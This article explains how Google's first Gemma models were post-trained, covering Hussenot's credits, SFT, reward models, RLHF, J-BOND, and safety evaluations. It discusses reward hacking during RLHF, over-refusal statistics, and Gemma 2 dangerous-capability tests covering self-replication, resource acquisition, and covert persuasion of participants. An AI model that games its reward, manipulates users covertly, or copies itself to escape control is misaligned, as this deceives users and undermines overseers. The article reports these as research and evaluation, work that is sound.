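# Léonard Hussenot and the post-training of Google's first Gemma models (2024)

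## Hussenot's documented part in Gemma

Gemma is a family of language models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, that anyone can download and run. Jeanine Banks and Tris Warkentin announced the first two models on Google's blog on 21 February 2024. By August 2026 the family had passed one billion downloads, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026). Léonard Hussenot, a research scientist at the laboratory, was one of twelve core contributors to the first models. He now leads the team in charge of Gemma's post-training, the part of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

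It is harder to establish how much of the 2024 work was Hussenot's own, because Google credited the models to a team and did not publish who did what.

### The models of February 2024

*Gemma*, the technical report on the release (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), describes models of two sizes, 2B and 7B, named for their approximate number of parameters in billions. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. The full counts are about 2.5 and 8.5 billion, including the tables that convert pieces of text into numbers. The team intended the 2B model for ordinary processors and for use directly on a device, and the 7B model for GPUs and Google's own TPUs, the specialised chips that run most AI models. The 2B model was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the 7B model on 6 trillion, taken from mostly English web pages, mathematics and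 code. The team drew the design and training methods from Gemini, Google's family of larger models, whose weights Google does not release.

Each size came in two forms, so there were four models to download. The pretrained model only continues the text a user gives it. The instruction-tuned (IT) model has gone through post-training and is meant to hold conversations and respond to requests.

Gemma is an open-weight family, which means that Google published the models' parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on a private machine, inspect its inner workings and change its behaviour with further training. With a closed model, users send their text to the company's servers, and the company can filter both the text and the response. Google released Gemma's weights and the code for running the models, but not the text they were trained on, and its terms of use forbid certain applications.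 The team argued that wide access would help safety research and small developers, and accepted that it could not take the release back.

### What post-training does

A pretrained model has learned only to assign probabilities to the next token. During pretraining, the computer compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next in a text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. Nothing in this procedure favours a helpful answer over any other plausible continuation. If a user types a geography question, the model may answer it, but it may also write four more geography questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

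Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining to make it follow instructions and behave acceptably. The Gemma team used two methods, one after the other.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The team assembles prompts with example responses, some written by people and some by other models, and trains the model to reproduce the responses. As in pretraining, the model predicts the next token and is adjusted based on how its prediction compares with the text, but the text now consists of requests and good answers. The model learns to answer requests with the tone and caution of the examples.

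The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses comparisons because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. Human raters choose between two responses to the same prompt. The team uses many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training fits the reward model to give higher numbers to the responses people preferred than to the ones they rejected. It can then score responses that no person has seen. In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

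In SFT the model learns only from responses that someone else wrote, while in RLHF it learns from its own responses, including poor ones, which the reward model scores low. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments and can be wrong, and training tends to push the policy toward responses that it overrates. Mesnard and colleagues nevertheless found that both SFT and RLHF were important for performance in automatic tests and human comparisons.

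### From imitation learning to Gemma

Before this work, Hussenot did research in the field that both methods come from. The career summary on Hussenot's homepage describes a doctorate on new algorithms for reinforcement learning and imitation learning, done between Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and the Lille centre of INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. It was a CIFRE doctorate, a French arrangement in which a company employs the student and an academic laboratory supervises the thesis.

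In imitation learning, an agent learns to do a task, such as steering a simulated robot, by copying recordings of someone doing it well. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns without demonstrations by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward for the outcome, and shifting towards the actions that earned more. SFT is imitation learning with written responses as the demonstrations, and RLHF is reinforcement learning with a response as the action and the reward model's score as the reward. A researcher trained in these subjects before chatbots were widely used would have found the problems familiar, including what to do when nobody can write down the right reward by hand.

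After the doctorate, Hussenot contributed to the post-training recipe of "numerous versions of Bard and Gemini". Bard was Google's first public chatbot, which the company later renamed Gemini. He gives no dates for this work, so it is unclear how much of it came before Gemma and how much ran alongside it. Mesnard and colleagues list instruction tuning and RLHF among what Gemma took from the Gemini programme, and they trained their reward model in much the same way.

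Hussenot also co-authored two papers on post-training in 2024. *WARM* describes averaging several reward models into one, and *BOND* describes training a model to produce on its first try the kind of response it would otherwise have to select from several. Robert Dadashi, another core contributor to Gemma, co-authored both.

### The credits, from Gemma 1 to Gemma 4

Mesnard and colleagues posted the technical report on the first Gemma models to arXiv on 13 March 2024, three weeks after the models' release. The fourth and latest version, posted on 16 April 2024, covers Gemma 1.1, the retrained instruction-tuned models that replaced the originals that month.

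In the revised version, Hussenot is listed eleventh of twelve core contributors, between Pouya Tafti and Pier Giuseppe Sessa. More than 70 further contributors follow in alphabetical order of first name, from Aakanksha to Zhitao. The order itself is evidence that Hussenot was not in this larger group, because if he were, his name would appear between Lars Lowe Sjoesund and Lisa Lee.

The citation on Google's *Model Page* for Gemma also names Hussenot. It refers readers to the models' entry on Kaggle, a platform for sharing data and models, and not to the technical report. It names ten people before "et al.", and Hussenot is the tenth. All ten are among the report's twelve core contributors, and the two missing are Shreya Pathak and Sessa. Hussenot's standing as a core contributor therefore does not depend on the April revision alone.

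Neither list matches names to tasks. The twelve core contributors were jointly responsible for a project that included data, architecture, pretraining, post-training and evaluation. Hussenot's doctorate, papers and later job strongly suggest that he worked on post-training in particular, but nothing in the 2024 credits confirms this. The credits also don't show finer details, such as who chose the example responses or who designed the reward model.

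The later credits show how his position changed.

| Models | Hussenot's credit | Dadashi's credit | Other leads in the credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | Core contributor | Core contributor | Leads: Armand Joulin, Noah Fiedel, Evan Senter. Technical leads: Alek Andreev, Kathleen Kenealy |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | Core contributor | Technical lead | Lead: Joulin. Technical leads: Kenealy, Andreev |
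| Gemma 3 (2025) | Technical lead | Technical lead | Lead: Joulin. Technical leads: Andreev, Cassidy Hardin |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Core contributor | Core contributor | None named |

Hussenot was thus first formally named as a lead in March 2025, with Gemma 3, about a year after the first release. He was listed as a "core contributor" again in 2026, but this was not a demotion, since the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal et al., 2026) lists more than 70 core contributors alphabetically and gives nobody a title. Joulin, who had led the three earlier generations, is in the same list.

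### Who led post-training

Two people describe themselves as leading Gemma's post-training. Dadashi, in *Robert Dadashi's Homepage*, describes leading it since late 2023 for Gemma 1, 2 and 3, and for Gemma 3n, a version for phones and other small devices. Dadashi's path resembles Hussenot's. Dadashi researched imitation learning and reinforcement learning between 2019 and 2022, then built the RLHF part of the first version of Bard in the winter of 2022–23.

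As of June 2026, Hussenot states on his homepage, "I lead the Gemma post-training team," but gives no starting date.

The two accounts need not conflict. Dadashi's list of models stops at Gemma 3n, so Hussenot may have taken over before Gemma 4. They may also have shared the job for a time, which would fit the Gemma 3 credits, where both are technical leads. But Gemma 4's absence from the list is weak evidence of a handover, because Dadashi writes in the present tense and a personal page can go a year without an update.

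Only Dadashi claims to have led the post-training of the first Gemma models, and Hussenot makes no claim about that period. The technical report does not settle the question, because it does not use the title "post-training lead". It lists Dadashi, who by this account was already in charge of post-training, third among the core contributors, with no special title. A core contributor in 2024 could therefore have been running part of the project. But calling Hussenot the leader of Gemma's post-training in February 2024 would assign him a job he held later and contradict the only account that covers that date.

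### Hussenot's public statements

The homepage also contains the only view of the work's purpose that Hussenot gives under his own name. He describes the team's mission as "to bring intelligence to everyone's device", for uses that are "local, fast, and private". The team aims to do this with "the most intelligent-per-byte models", meaning models that are as capable as possible for a given amount of memory.

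People can run small models on their own phones or laptops, so their text does not have to travel to a company's server. This saves time and keeps the text private. The team had already designed the 2B model of 2024 for use on devices. Running models this way also makes post-training more important. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters and correct mistakes after launch, but when a model runs on somebody else's laptop, much of its good behaviour has to be in the weights at release, and the owner can still train it away.

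Hussenot does not draw that last conclusion on the page, and does not discuss alignment, misuse or the risks of open weights there. The Gemma team as a whole takes positions on all of these in the technical report, including the judgement that the benefits of releasing Gemma outweighed the risks. The report credits more than a hundred people besides Hussenot, so his credit is not enough to attribute any particular argument to him.

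## Tuning the models: example responses, reward model and reinforcement learning

Mesnard and colleagues briefly describe the post-training of the first Gemma models, giving the methods but almost no numbers. Papers that Hussenot co-wrote in the same year contain some of the missing details, and one of them names an algorithm that the Gemma report does not.

### Choosing the example responses

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the team used only English text, and some of the examples were synthetic (generated by language models). The main decision was which sets of examples to include and in what proportions.

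The team made this decision using a model judge, a larger language model that picks the better of two responses. A test model and a baseline model responded to the same prompts, which the team had kept out of the training data. The team shuffled each pair of responses so that their order didn't show which model had written which, and the judge then picked one. Different sets of prompts tested different abilities, such as following instructions, factual accuracy, creativity and safety. To bring the judge's choices closer to human ones, the team gave it written criteria and principles and used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before choosing.

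Model judges are fast and cheap, but whatever a judge systematically favours can end up in the tuned model. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. A mixture full of long answers will then win comparisons without being more useful, the team will adopt it, and SFT will produce a wordy model. Shuffling the answers removes any advantage of coming first, but not a bias towards length or style. In *WARM*, a paper on reward models, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) also warn that AI preference labels can depend on how researchers prompt the labelling model, so the written criteria can add errors too. The risk is greater if the judge is closely related to the model that generated the synthetic responses, because the two may share habits of style. The Gemma team named neither model and did not publish how often its judge agreed with people.

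The team filtered the synthetic examples to remove certain personal information, unsafe or toxic responses, and duplicates. It also removed responses in which the model misidentified itself, for example as another company's chatbot, a mistake that SFT would have trained Gemma to repeat.

The team also included examples meant to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Following Gemini, it used examples of attribution, in which the answer relies on text in the prompt, and examples of hedging and refusal. Mesnard and colleagues found that these improved factuality scores without lowering other scores, but gave no figures. The likely reason is that a model shown only confident answers will also answer confidently when it learned nothing about the subject in pretraining. Too many refusals would make the model less useful, though. The team chose the final mixture to improve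 helpfulness while limiting unsafe responses and hallucinations, but did not publish how it balanced these goals.

Each example also used special tokens, reserved in the tokenizer, to mark the start and end of each turn in the conversation. A label after the start token shows whether the turn belongs to the user or the model. The team used this format in both SFT and RLHF. Anyone who runs the model has to use it too, because input without the markers is unlike anything in post-training, and Mesnard and colleagues warn that the responses will very likely be worse.

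### From human choices to a score

The human preferences for the reward model were also in English only. The team fitted the reward model to them with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that relates paired comparisons to scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater will choose a is 50%. If a scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, since 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, and if it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%.

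Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If response a scores 1 higher than b and the rater chose a, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose b, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is almost three times as strong. When raters disagree and 73% of them choose a, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, so training does not push the gap wider. The loss depends only on gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 is good or bad only relative to other scores.

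The quality of the reward model is limited by the quality of the raters' choices it learns from. In the WARM paper, Ramé and colleagues point out that tired or confused raters fall back on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. They cite an agreement rate of only 72.6% between raters for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

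In the first version of the report, Mesnard and colleagues named the algorithm as a variant of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method from 1992, with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. The standard objective for this kind of training is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

where x is a prompt, y is a response from the policy π, and E is the average over prompts and responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. The number β sets the price of moving. In practice, the computer charges each response separately:

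adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))

The fraction compares how probable the response is under the policy with how probable it was under the SFT model. One update then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a response to a training prompt.
2. The reward model scores the response.
3. The computer calculates the response's probability under both models and subtracts the penalty.
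4. In most variants it also subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually earns on such a prompt. Better-than-usual responses come out positive and worse ones negative.
5. It adjusts the policy's weights to make the response more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

The reward applies to the whole response, so a high reward also makes the response's weaker sentences more probable. These errors tend to cancel out over many responses.

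The following numbers are invented, with β set to 0.1, and show the penalty reversing a ranking of two responses to the same prompt.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Probability compared with the SFT model | 1,000 times as high | 2 times as high |
| Penalty (0.1 × natural logarithm of the ratio) | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Adjusted reward | 1.31 | 1.53 |

A 7% rise in the probability of each token is enough to produce a ratio of 1,000 over a response of 100 tokens. If β were 0.01, the penalties would be a tenth as large and A would stay ahead.

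The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_SFT(y) · exp(r(y)/β), a known result stated in *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024). The gap of 0.4 between A and B would multiply the SFT model's odds of A over B by e⁴, or about 55, with β at 0.1, but by only about 1.5 with β at 1. A response that the SFT model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

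Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) showed in *WARP*, another paper Hussenot co-wrote, what happens to Gemma 7B when β is too low or too high. Without a penalty, the score rose sharply, but within about 1,000 of the planned 9,000 steps the KL reached 200, the limit at which they stopped a run. They attribute most of that rise to reward hacking. The score levelled off early at about −0.62 with β at 0.1, and at about −0.46 with β at 0.01. These were research runs, so they do not show what value of β was used for the released models.

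### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is possible because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on. As the policy changes, it produces responses less like them, and training reinforces any that the reward model scores too highly. If raters slightly favoured longer answers, the reward model may reward length, and the policy can then produce answers longer than any the raters saw. The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts but does not correct the reward model's errors.

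Researchers cannot detect the problem from the score itself, which keeps rising. In the WARM experiments, Ramé and colleagues therefore tracked a second score, from a larger reward model not used in training. This second score at first rose along with the main one, then collapsed as training continued.

The Gemma team ran a similar check with a model judge, separate from the reward model, that compared the policy's responses with those of baseline models. If the reward model's score keeps rising while the judge chooses the policy's responses less often, the policy is probably hacking the reward. The team also used these comparisons to tune the training settings.

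This check misses any errors that the judge and the reward model share. If both score longer answers higher, the judge will also score padded answers too high. Ramé and colleagues' second reward model had the advantage of separate pretraining, but the Gemma team did not publish how its judge and reward model were related. The team also used model judges to choose the SFT data, so the same bias could enter at both stages. The human comparisons of the final candidates were a more independent test.

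### The algorithm behind Gemma 1.1

In the revised version of the report, which covers Gemma 1.1, Mesnard and colleagues replace the references to REINFORCE and the KL penalty with only a mention of "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm".

Later that year, Sessa and colleagues reported that the algorithm used for both sizes of Gemma 1.1 was J-BOND, the practical version of their method. Google also used it for two related sets of models, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Hussenot is the third of the paper's twenty authors, after Sessa and Dadashi. His authorship is stronger evidence that he worked on post-training than anything in the Gemma credits, but it concerns the April models and does not show which part of the algorithm he contributed.

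BOND ("best-of-N distillation") is named after best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. This improves quality but takes N times as much computation per answer, so BOND trains the model to match that quality with a single response.

J-BOND does this repeatedly with N = 2. For each prompt, it takes one response from the policy and two from an anchor, a model whose weights are a moving average of the policy's weights. It trains the policy to imitate the better of the two anchor responses, much as in SFT. The policy's own response receives a reward of −log 16, or about −2.8, if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. An additional KL penalty can keep the policy close to the anchor, which moves as the policy improves. In the ideal case, ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024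 responses.

J-BOND uses only the order of the scores, so a response with a very high score is rewarded no more than one that narrowly wins. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that ignoring the size of the scores makes the method more robust to reward hacking. But the anchor moves, so nothing permanently keeps the policy near the original SFT model. In their tests on Gemma 7B, the policy moved steadily further from the SFT model throughout training, so the choice of when to stop is important.

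In the same tests, J-BOND scored higher than REINFORCE for a given amount of drift at all four penalty strengths tried, from 0.001 to 1. But the scores came from the reward model that both methods were optimising, so this result cannot rule out reward hacking.

A comparison in the WARP paper suggests that the new algorithm may not have been the main reason Gemma 1.1 was better. Ramé and colleagues compared several models' responses with those of Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open-weight model from the French company Mistral, on a scale where 0 is a tie and 0.5 means "slightly better". Gemma 1.0 7B averaged −0.08 and Gemma 1.1 7B averaged 0.08. A Gemma 7B that they had trained with ordinary REINFORCE and a moving anchor averaged 0.07. The improvement could have come largely from the moving anchor, better data or a better reward model, but no published experiment separates their effects.

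Knowing the algorithm is also not enough to repeat the training. The team never published the example responses, the human preferences, or the number of each. It gave no penalty strength for Gemma 1.0, and Sessa and colleagues list settings for their experiments but do not state that Gemma 1.1 used them. The team also published no ablations of post-training, which are runs that leave out one ingredient to measure its effect, so readers have to trust that SFT and RLHF both mattered and that the examples of refusal helped.

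### Later recipes

WARM appeared in January 2024, a month before the first Gemma models, with Hussenot as third author. It averages the weights of reward models that start from the same pretrained model but train with different settings and on the data in different orders. Averaging tends to reduce the quirks of a single run, and the result takes no more computation to run than one reward model. On a summarisation task, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons judged by a language model. In slides on the project, Ramé, then a student researcher at Google, presents the idea as an application of doctoral work on generalisation. Mesnard and colleagues do not cite WARM, so their report gives no evidence that Gemma 1 used it.

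WARP applies averaging to the policy. It trains several policies separately, each anchored to a moving average of itself, and merges them into one. It then moves the merged model partway back towards the starting point, which recovers some of what training erased. Another round can begin from there.

The Gemma team adopted these ideas in stages. *Gemma 2* (2024), the team's report on the second generation, describes an RLHF algorithm similar to that of Gemma 1.1, so presumably a form of J-BOND. The team used a new reward model, about ten times the size of the policy and better suited to multi-turn conversations, and averaged models from runs with different settings. For SFT, a larger teacher model now wrote most of the responses. Some of the prompts were questions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the team didn't use the answers in that collection.

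For the third generation, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP together. The team also added rewards based on running the model's code and checking its answers to mathematics problems against known solutions. These leave less room for reward hacking than a learned score, because a wrong answer gets no reward however well the model presents it, but they only work where a computer can check the result. Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 2 27B. The team had also changed the pretraining, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to the new rewards.

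The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* of 2026 describes an approach similar to Gemma 3's, but adds a thinking mode that lets the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The team still filters out examples with the same four problems as in 2024 and includes examples of attribution, hedging and refusal.

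## Testing safety: what was measured and found

Before releasing the first Gemma models, the team had human raters compare the final candidates with Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size. It also ran standard benchmarks for toxicity and social bias, and checked how much training text the pretrained models could repeat.

### Human comparisons

The raters compared responses to two sets of prompts that the team had kept out of training. About 400 prompts tested basic safety, and about 1,000 tested creative writing, coding and following instructions. Mesnard and colleagues give these win rates against Mistral, with 95% confidence intervals:

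| Model | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 2B | 56.5% (54.4–58.6) | 41.6% (39.5–43.7) |
| Gemma 1.0 7B | 58.0% (55.9–60.1) | 51.7% (49.6–53.8) |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 60.1% (57.3–62.8) | 45.0% (43.1–46.9) |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63.5% (60.7–66.1) | 61.2% (59.3–63.0) |

On the safety prompts, raters preferred Gemma 1.0 7B's response in 42.9% of comparisons, preferred the other response in 26.9%, and rated 30.2% as ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives Gemma a win rate of 58.0% (42.9 + 30.2/2).

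The interval for Gemma 1.0 7B on instruction following runs from 49.6% to 53.8%. It includes 50%, the result of an even contest, so it does not show that Gemma was better than Mistral. The intervals may also be too narrow. With one rating for each of the 400 safety prompts, the margin would be about 4 points either way, but the published margin for Gemma 1.0 7B is 2.1. Presumably several raters judged each prompt. Ratings of the same prompt tend to agree, so if the team treated them as independent, the true uncertainty is larger.

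Gemma 1.1, which the team trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, did better on both sets. On safety, though, most of the 7B model's gain came from ties turning into wins. Raters still preferred Mistral's response 24.6% of the time, down only slightly from 26.9%.

The 2B models beat Mistral on safety but lost to it on instruction following. A weak model can do well on safety because a short refusal is often the best response to a harmful request, and it can write one as well as a strong model can.

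A win rate cannot show how often a model gives harmful responses. A model that helps with half of dangerous requests will still beat one that helps with most of them. This matters here because Mistral's models were easy to beat on safety. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave more than 50 models 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories, and found that the Mistral series complied with more than half. They counted a response as compliance if it gave substantial help, even with a warning attached. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) needed a model that would answer almost any prompt, and picked the next version of the same Mistral model because it had no "safety moderation".

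Gemma 1.1 7B looked much worse against a stronger opponent. In *Gemma 2*, the team compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a different set of safety prompts, where its win rate was 42.8% and it lost 51.8% of comparisons. These prompts may have been harder or easier than the earlier ones, so the gap between 63.5% and 42.8% can't be attributed to the opponent alone. Still, the 63.5% figure is not a general measure of how safe the model was.

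### Benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness

The automated benchmarks measure several different things, and a higher score is not always better.

RealToxicity and Toxigen test for toxic language. In RealToxicity, the model continues sentence openings taken from the web, and a classifier scores the continuations. Toxigen uses machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without obvious slurs. The Gemma team reports average toxicity for both, so lower scores are better.

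BBQ tests models with questions about people from different social groups. Suppose a text mentions an old man and a young man trying to book a taxi with a phone app, and the question is who struggled with the app. Without that information in the text, the question is ambiguous and the right answer is that it cannot be determined. When the text includes it, the model should answer accordingly, even if the answer goes against the stereotype. The score is accuracy, so higher is better.

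Winogender and WinoBias test whether a model can work out which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about occupations, such as one about a nurse and a patient. In WinoBias, type 1 sentences require knowledge of the world to resolve the pronoun, while grammar is enough for type 2. Higher accuracy is better, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the errors follow gender stereotypes. Guessing between the two people gives about 50%, and some of Gemma's scores are not far above that.

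CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, and measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. In the original design, the ideal score is 50%, meaning no preference. In BOLD, the model continues passages about people of different professions, genders, races, religions and political views. Researchers can score the resulting text for sentiment, toxicity or other qualities. The Gemma team did not name its measure, so it is unclear whether a higher or lower score is better.

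TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The team used a multiple-choice version that measures how much probability the model assigns to the true answers, so a higher score is better.

The following scores use the revised figures for Mistral and Gemma 1.0.

| Benchmark | Better score | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Gemma 1.0 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity | Lower | 8.44 | 7.90 | 8.04 |
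| Toxigen | Lower | 61.77 | 39.59 | 38.75 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Higher | 97.53 | 92.54 | 86.06 |
| BBQ, unambiguous | Higher | 84.45 | 71.99 | 85.08 |
| Winogender | Higher | 64.30 | 54.17 | 57.64 |
| WinoBias, type 1 | Higher | 65.72 | 59.09 | 59.22 |
| WinoBias, type 2 | Higher | 84.53 | 92.23 | 89.20 |
| TruthfulQA | Higher | 48.54 | 44.84 | 45.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Nearer 50 | 32.76 | 51.33 | 49.67 |
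| BOLD | Unclear | 46.00 | 49.08 | – |

The largest change from Gemma 1.0 to 1.1 is in BBQ. Accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 92.54% to 86.06%, while accuracy on unambiguous ones rose from 71.99% to 85.08%. Gemma 1.1 probably gave a definite answer more often, which helps when the text contains the answer and hurts when it doesn't. The average of the two scores rose, but errors nearly doubled, from 7.5% to 13.9%, on the ambiguous questions, where a definite answer can only be based on prejudice or chance.

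Part of the change could also come from the test itself. In the model card, Mesnard and colleagues label the ambiguous questions 1-shot, meaning the prompt contained one worked example, but *Gemma 2* labels the same Gemma 1.1 scores 4-shot. If the 4-shot label is right and Gemma 1.0 had only one example, the two versions were tested with different prompts.

### The claim of six wins

Mesnard and colleagues conclude that their models outperform competitors on "6 standard safety benchmarks". The table includes only one competitor, because the team could not run the tests on Meta's LLaMA-2 under its licence.

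With the revised scores, Gemma 1.0 7B clearly beats Mistral on three of the ten rows: RealToxicity, Toxigen and WinoBias type 2. It also beats Mistral on CrowS-Pairs if the ideal score is 50 or if higher is better, and on BOLD if higher is better. Mistral wins the other five.

The sixth win probably came from TruthfulQA. In the first version of the report, Mistral scored 44.2, Gemma 2B scored 44.84 and Gemma 7B scored 31.81, so Gemma reached six wins only if the 2B model's score was counted. The revised version swaps the two Gemma scores, giving the 7B model 44.84, which would have beaten Mistral's old score. But it also raises Mistral's score to 48.54, so Gemma no longer wins on TruthfulQA, though the count of six remains in the text. Mistral's scores on BOLD and Toxigen also changed, from 38.21 to 46.0 and from 60.26 to 61.77, without changing which model was ahead.

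Gemma 1.1 7B has four clear wins, including one by only 0.6 points on unambiguous BBQ questions. CrowS-Pairs could again add a fifth. A sixth would have to come from BOLD, but the model card has no BOLD score for this model.

The model card also still lists the Gemma 1.0 TruthfulQA scores in their original order. The swap looks like the correction of a labelling mistake, but the Gemma 1.1 scores do not help confirm this because they are almost the same for both sizes (44.24 and 45.34).

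Even the correct count would be a poor summary of safety, because most of these benchmarks test for offensive language or stereotypes and none tests whether a model will help someone who asks for dangerous instructions. The human safety prompts come closer to testing that.

### Memorised training text

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, which may expose private information. Post-training does not necessarily prevent this, since some attacks can make a tuned model repeat training text.

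The team tested the pretrained models for memorisation. It took 10,000 documents from each corpus in the training data, gave the models the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether the next 50 tokens they produced matched the original exactly. The test is demanding because an ordinary user would rarely have the exact opening of a training document. Mesnard and colleagues regard the result as a reasonable upper bound on memorisation.

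They first compared Gemma with PaLM and PaLM 2, two earlier Google models, on text that was in both Gemma's and PaLM's training data, and found that Gemma memorised it at a much lower rate. But there was little shared text, so they considered a rate for the whole training set more reliable. By that measure, Gemma memorised about as much as PaLM. Including near matches, with an edit distance of up to 10%, increased the amount of memorised text by about 50%.

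A Google tool then searched the memorised passages for personal data, such as names and email addresses, and sorted what it found into three levels of severity. The team called the highest level "sensitive" and the other two "personal". The tool found some personal data but no sensitive data. It matches patterns without using context and flags many harmless strings, so the team thinks the amount of personal data is an overestimate. But the tool can also miss private facts written in ordinary prose, and finding no sensitive data in a sample does not rule out rare cases.

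### Red teaming

In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. Mesnard and colleagues mention internal red teaming in the technical report but publish no results. In the model card, they add that several teams did this work, each with its own goals and measures. They also list tests for "dangerous capabilities", including knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

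The card reports that, overall, the models were "within acceptable thresholds" for Google's internal policies on child safety, harmful content, bias, memorisation and large-scale harms. It doesn't state the thresholds or how close the models came to them. Readers have figures for stereotypes and toxic language, but must rely on Google's statement for the most serious risks.

### An outside test of refusals

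Cui and colleagues tested 32 models for over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model should answer a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for.

To produce such prompts in large numbers, they had one of Mistral's larger models write harmful requests and rewrite each as five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether each new prompt was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts. The researchers selected about 1,000 hard ones that at least three leading models had refused. They also kept 600 harmful prompts, so that a model could not do well by answering everything.

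Gemma 7B refused 26.3% of the harmless prompts in the main comparison, compared with 6.7% for GPT-4o and 87.4% for LLaMA-2 7B. These rates are much higher than in ordinary conversation, because the researchers chose prompts that models tend to refuse. They list Gemma 7B without a version number, so it could be Gemma 1.0 or 1.1.

By this measure, the first Gemma was fairly permissive for a small open model. That is good for users with innocent questions, but it may also have answered more harmful ones. Across the 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, so models that refused few harmless prompts usually refused fewer harmful ones too. There are exceptions, so the correlation doesn't show how Gemma in particular behaved. Still, a moderate refusal rate is consistent with the human comparisons, where Gemma was safer than Mistral and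 less safe than GPT-4o.

### Safety tests from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4

Gemma 2 did much better with human raters than Gemma 1.1 7B. *Gemma 2* reports safety win rates against GPT-4o of 55% to 57.8% for its three sizes and 42.8% for the older model. Some of the improvement may be due to greater caution, since Gemma 2 9B refused 80.0% of the harmless prompts in Cui and colleagues' comparison, about three times the rate of Gemma 7B. Average toxicity hardly changed between Gemma 1.1 7B and Gemma 2 9B, going from 8.04 to 8.25 on RealToxicity and from 38.75 to 39.30 on Toxigen, so these benchmarks evidently do not measure what the raters saw improve.

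The team also published figures for Gemma 2's dangerous capabilities, which it had not done for Gemma 1. In one set of tests, models had to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. Gemma 2 27B solved 34 of 76 challenges in a public collection, one of 13 in a harder collection of Google's own, and none of 13 from the training site Hack the Box. CodeGemma 7B, a programming model from the first generation, solved 12 of the 76 and none of the others. CodeGemma's result is indirect but reassuring evidence about Gemma 1, because a model specialised in code should be better at hacking than a general one of the same size.

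Other tests measured whether Gemma 2 27B could copy itself to new machines and acquire the resources to keep running. It completed 22 of 45 intermediate steps but none of the ten full tasks, the easiest of which was installing a Bitcoin wallet. In a persuasion test, participants thought they were talking to a chatbot that would help them learn, but the model had secret instructions to get them to do something risky. It persuaded 34% to click a suspicious link and 11% to run unreadable code. Participants were paid and had reason to trust what they saw, so the rates could be lower elsewhere. The team reported only that the model's CBRN knowledge was low.

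The memorisation rate also fell, to below 0.1% for Gemma 2, and only 0.00026% of the memorised data contained lower-severity personal information. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* found no personal information at any severity level in the memorised outputs, although near matches were now about 24 times as common as exact ones.

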